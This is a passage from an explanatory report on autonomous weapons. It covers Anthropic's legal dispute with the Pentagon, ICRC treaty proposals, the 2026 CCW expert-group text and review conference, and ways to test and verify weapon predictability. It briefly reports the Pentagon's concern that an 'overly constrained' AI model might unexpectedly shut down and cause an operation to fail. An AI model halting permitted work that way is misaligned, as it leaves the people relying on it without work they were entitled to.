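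The department objected to a supplier setting the limits. Its under secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military" (Fortune, 2026). In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain under two laws, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

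Both sides were arguing partly about reliability. Anthropic feared that a model would attack the wrong people. The majority of the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Testers could try to measure both kinds of failure, much as they count the munition's false attacks and missed targets. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon had acted within its powers, so their rulings do not settle whether Claude could safely guide a weapon.

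Anthropic's argument is also narrower than the argument for a ban. It concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, so it does not apply to the Phalanx and may not apply to a small classifier that recognises only vehicles. Cummings is harsher about the models, calling generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons. But this judgement relies partly on the poor spatial reasoning of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and weaknesses of that kind can disappear within a few years.

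Amodei's statement does not specify a failure rate or a set of trials that would change the company's position. Critics could therefore object that an impossibly high standard would turn "not yet" into a permanent ban, or that a low one would protect nobody. The Pentagon's offer to use the models for any lawful purpose has the same weakness, because the law doesn't set a failure rate either.

### What perfect tests would leave unanswered

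If testers could learn the exact chance of every kind of wrong attack, in every place and against every enemy, some objections to autonomous weapons would disappear, but others would be just as strong.

| Objection | Would perfect tests answer it? |
|---|---|
| The weapon may attack the wrong people | Yes, if commanders used it only where the chance was low enough |
| One fault may affect every copy | Yes, because testers would find the fault before fielding |
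| Errors may fall more heavily on some groups | Mostly, because testers could measure the errors for each group |
| Nobody may be answerable for a wrongful death | Partly |
| Developers may need mass surveillance to train and test the software | No |
| Governments may use the weapons to frighten protesters | No |
| No machine should decide to kill a person | No |

Human Rights Watch, which raises most of these objections, argues that courts would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine that the operator could not understand, and that victims would struggle to sue its programmers. Perfect tests would remove much of the unpredictability. A commander who knew that a launch had an 18 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and launched anyway, would be accountable for that decision. If the chance was 1 in 100,000 and somebody died, there might be no one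 to blame, but the same is true when a well-made shell falls short. A state could still compensate victims without proof that anyone was at fault.

More testing could strengthen the privacy objection. To test how well software recognises people, developers need pictures and recordings of many people, including members of every group the software might treat unfairly. Testing a weapon that recognises only launchers requires much less personal data. Reliability might also make a weapon at a demonstration more frightening, since protesters would know that it rarely misses.

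The objection from dignity does not depend on error rates. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and that software which selects people by their shape or heat reduces them to data. It says this problem would remain even if technology overcame the difficulty of assessing targets. Critics can reply that an artillery shell cannot understand the value of a life either, and that gunners often don't see the people they kill. Supporters can answer that when a shell is fired, a person has at least decided to attack that place at that time. But a commander who launches an autonomous munition also chooses a place and a time, so the difference may be smaller than it seems.

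The argument that it violates human dignity for a machine to decide to kill someone cannot justify a full ban by itself, because some autonomous weapons don't attack people. The Phalanx, for example, can shoot down missiles. The munition is a harder case because, although its software is designed to detect only vehicles, a launcher usually has a crew, and the strike would kill them based on a score that no person checked.

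## Banning only unpredictable weapons, and other treaty proposals

Most proposals for new law on autonomous weapons would not ban them all. The usual proposal, which diplomats call a two-tier approach, is a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. One proposed prohibition covers weapons whose effects nobody can predict, so governments would need test evidence to identify them.

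### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used such that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended prohibiting those that target people. Under its proposal, states could use other autonomous weapons, but only with limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and with a person able to supervise and step in.

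The ban on targeting people doesn't depend on test results. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire the weapons. The ban would not cover the hypothetical munition because it targets vehicles, although its strikes would often kill a launcher's crew.

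The ICRC would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but they may have got off by the time the weapon strikes. A launcher's status changes much less often, so a classifier that recognises launchers will usually pick lawful targets, with exceptions such as a launcher in a museum.

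### What evidence would put the munition on either side

A weapon can be predictable without being reliable. If a munition consistently makes a wrong attack on about 18 per cent of missions in repeated trials over a farming district, a ban on unpredictable weapons would not forbid its launch there, though other rules on protecting civilians might. A munition that has flown 300 times over desert without a wrong attack may still be unpredictable over farmland, because nobody knows whether the desert results apply there.

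One way to test predictability is to score the testers' forecasts. Before flying at each of 20 unfamiliar sites, testers could write down a range that they are 90 per cent sure will contain the number of wrong dives in 50 flights. If that 90 per cent is accurate, about 18 of the 20 forecasts should hold, and there is a 4 per cent chance that 15 or fewer will. Testers whose ranges hold 60 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of getting 16 or more right, so 16 would be a workable pass mark. The rules would also have to stop testers from writing "between 0 and 50" every time, since that range is always right. The trial would take 1,000 flights, or 100 days at ten flights a day.

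The ICRC's wording also requires people to understand and explain the effects, so forecasts alone would not be enough.

| Evidence | Suggests regulation | Suggests prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts at 20 unfamiliar sites | 16 or more hold | 15 or fewer hold |
| Wrong dives in trials | Engineers can find the cause and reproduce the error | Engineers cannot tell why the score was high |
| Planned area of use | Similar to the test sites | Unlike anywhere tested |
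| Software | The version tested | A later version that nobody has retested |

Using the same munition could be lawful or unlawful under the rule, depending on where the commander sends it. The ICRC allows for this by writing "designed or used". A state could lawfully keep the munition for dry open country but would break the rule by launching it over a harbour town.

The forecasting trial would also miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 missions, and any decoy the enemy invents afterwards. A pass would show that testers understand how the munition usually behaves. Governments would still have to decide how much understanding is "sufficient", since neither the ICRC's wording nor the Pentagon's "sufficient confidence" gives a number.

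### The UN text, clause by clause

States have discussed these ideas in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The group decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. On September 4, 2026, it adopted a set of "elements of an instrument", which could become the basis of a treaty but binds nobody. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 18, 2025, shows the earlier wording. Automatic transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) cover the arguments of the final week, but they are not official records.

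The text's definition draws much the same line as the Pentagon's directive. The chair explained in a statement in the United Nations record of September 4 that a weapon sent against a formation that personnel have identified may fall outside the definition. A weapon that picks its own targets from a class, such as the munition, falls within it.

The December draft prohibits using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. This clause is the closest to the ICRC's first prohibition, but it leaves out the ICRC's demand that people be able to explain the effects.

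It also covers only use. Another clause called on states to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. The chair deleted it on September 3, according to the United Nations transcript, because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Without that clause, a state could build and sell thousands of munitions before the text required anyone to check whether their effects were predictable.

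The December draft calls for states to confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The term "military objects" is looser than the ICRC's limit to objects that are military "by nature", which earlier drafts used. The draft also calls for a way to deactivate the weapons in time, "and/or" a self-destruct mechanism. The munition has a search box and destroys itself after 40 minutes, so it would probably comply without a radio link. Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through real-time learning. The munition's classifier is fixed between updates, so it would comply with that too.

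In December the text recommended "testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft called for testing in "realistic and variable" environments. By September 2 the chair had proposed dropping both adjectives. Mexico and Australia wanted "realistic" back. Spain was content with a plain reference to testing, and Britain argued that simulations might not always be necessary.

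Utrecht University's delegation warned that without the word "variable", the clause would allow tests in a narrow set of environments unlike those of actual use. It suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. This is the most useful of the proposed wordings, because 300 flights over one empty test range would satisfy a plain duty to test but not a duty to test where the army expects to fight.

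On September 3 the chair also softened the purpose of the testing clause. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that the people responsible for a weapon understand its capabilities and limitations. Under the new version, it was enough that these "can be understood". A state could arguably meet that standard with a good test report, even if no commander had read it.

The December draft did not mention predictability or reliability. By July, a clause required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it also mentioned traceability and explainability. The United Arab Emirates and others asked what standard this set. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" in the clause. Britain objected that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning and wanted to drop "traceable". On September 3, the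 chair tried to save the clause by adding an explanation of the terms. Human Rights Watch reports that the text adopted the next day no longer mentions predictability or reliability.

Utrecht's delegation had argued that the substance could be kept without the words, since anticipating a weapon's effects means predicting them. This is a fair point about predictability, but it is less reassuring about reliability, because a commander can correctly anticipate that a weapon will often hit the wrong target.

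The text calls for legal weapons reviews like those under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and for further reviews after some modifications. Ukraine described such reviews as an emerging international standard, whether or not a state has joined the protocol. Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, joined the consensus on the understanding that each state reviews weapons only as its own obligations require.

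Delegates also argued over which updates should trigger another review. The December draft said those with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant", and Britain proposed "material", which the chair adopted on September 3. Developers often can't tell whether retraining a learned classifier has changed what the munition attacks until they test it, so under either adjective they would have to test every update to find out which ones need review.

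Utrecht's delegation proposed that states keep operational logs good enough to reconstruct how a weapon behaved. The munition would fail this requirement because no record survives its explosion.

Austria later complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

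### The November 2026 review conference

The group passed its text to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with it. A committee chair from Peru had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. On October 29, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and nine countries abstained.

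The conference ended on November 21 with a weaker mandate. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that has criticised the states opposing negotiations, but Jurist, a legal news service, gives a similar account of the result.

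Russia holds that existing law is enough. At a September meeting to prepare the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, the Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons but wants each state to choose how.

On September 3 the US delegate said the draft seemed to handle the two-tier approach well and to be a solid enough basis for further work, and that the main remaining task was to state the law accurately. At the review conference, however, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. It seems to object more to a binding treaty than to much of the draft's content.

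China supported further work on a mandate acceptable to everyone. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The widely quoted figure of 98 supporting states comes from a tally by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

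Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Any obligation to test weapons will depend as much on the instrument's wording as on its legal form. A binding protocol that says only that states "should" test their weapons will not oblige them to do so.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, without the opponents. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged them in August to go ahead even if not all states joined. Governments took this route with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Both treaties ban weapons that investigators can recognise from their remains. Compliance with a duty to test would be harder to check from remains, because identical drones may have had very different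 trials.

### Whether anyone could enforce a testing duty

Even if a treaty required every state to test autonomous weapons in representative conditions, other governments would seldom see the results, because they reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. The December draft only encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey put on record that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data.

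A published summary would be weak evidence, because a state could choose which trials to publish. A munition that fails once in 100 flights has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. If its developer runs five such series and publishes only the best, the chance that the published series shows no failures rises to about 22 per cent, or about 64 per cent with 20 series. Medical journals deal with this problem by requiring researchers to register drug trials before enrolling patients. Armies could register each trial with a neutral body before the first flight, without disclosing the details, so that others could at least notice when results were missing.

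Software can also change after an inspection. An inspector who counts missiles can be fairly sure that the number will be the same next week, but a technician can replace a classifier in minutes. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would help because it changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal the file's contents. A state could deposit the hash of the version it tested. If investigators later recovered a munition's memory, they could check whether it carried that version. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a related use of hashes in 2013, to authenticate sealed records of attacks.

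This method would expose some cheating, but only after an attack and only if the memory survived. It would not show whether the tests were any good. A developer who updates the software every week would deposit a new hash every week, and outsiders could not tell from the hashes whether the new versions were safer.

The CCW has no inspectorate like the one that checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Even with inspectors, states would need to agree on what counts as a pass. One army might test a weapon in 300 flights over an empty range and another in 300 flights over working farms, and both could truthfully report no failures. A court or an inspector could easily find a breach if a state had done no tests, but would struggle to prove that its tests were too easy.

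### Shared standards, exchanges and a moratorium

Shared standards would address the lack of a common pass mark. In 2025, Brazil submitted a working paper on using a robotics standard from the engineering body IEEE to build confidence between states (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The standard is an ontology, an agreed set of terms and the relations between them. It could help engineers in two countries mean the same thing by "autonomous", but it would not set a maximum acceptable number of wrong attacks.

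A standard for the tests could specify how many unfamiliar sites to use, require civilian traffic and set out how to report failures. The exact scenes should probably not be published, because developers could train their classifiers on them and an enemy could look for decoys that were not on the list. A neutral laboratory could keep the scenes secret, if rival states trusted it.

Airlines have a strong reason to meet foreign safety standards because they want to land at foreign airports, but an army does not need its enemy's permission to launch a drone. The most practical enforcement may therefore come from buyers and allies, who can refuse a weapon unless its maker shows them the test results. That would put pressure on exporters but not on a state that builds weapons for itself.

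States may find it easier to agree to exchange review practices, because this requires less of them. Britain told the expert group that voluntary exchange could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. A government could describe how it chooses test sites, when it repeats a review and who can reject a weapon, without revealing any test scores. Countries with no review procedure could copy a good one. But a state can describe an excellent procedure and not follow it, so an exchange is more useful for improving reviews than for detecting states that break their own rules.

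A moratorium would prevent the use of an autonomous weapon until it had passed agreed tests. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons until states had agreed an international framework. He included testing among the activities to suspend. A moratorium that ends when weapons pass tests would have to allow testing, or nobody could gather the evidence needed to end it.

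The agreed test for the munition might require developers to show a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 in declared conditions. That would take about ten months of flights without a failure, and the count would restart whenever developers retrained the classifier. An army at peace might accept the delay, but one under attack and facing launchers in new paint would be strongly tempted to break the moratorium, and its allies might not object.

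The rule for ending the moratorium could also affect who benefits from it. If it lasted until every state agreed on the tests, one state could make it permanent by refusing. If it expired on a fixed date, states that opposed new rules could wait for it to end. Violations would also be hard to detect, because no instrument can show from a distance that an army has changed the software in a drone. The main nuclear powers observed moratoria on test explosions for decades after 1996, even though the treaty banning such explosions had not taken effect, but seismographs could have exposed a violation.

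A narrower moratorium might be easier to monitor. States could agree not to launch autonomous munitions over towns, or in large salvos, until they had settled on tests for those uses. Outsiders can often see where munitions fall and roughly how many arrive, even if they cannot inspect the software. Investigators would still have to show that a particular munition had chosen its own target, which is difficult if all that remains is a damaged circuit board.
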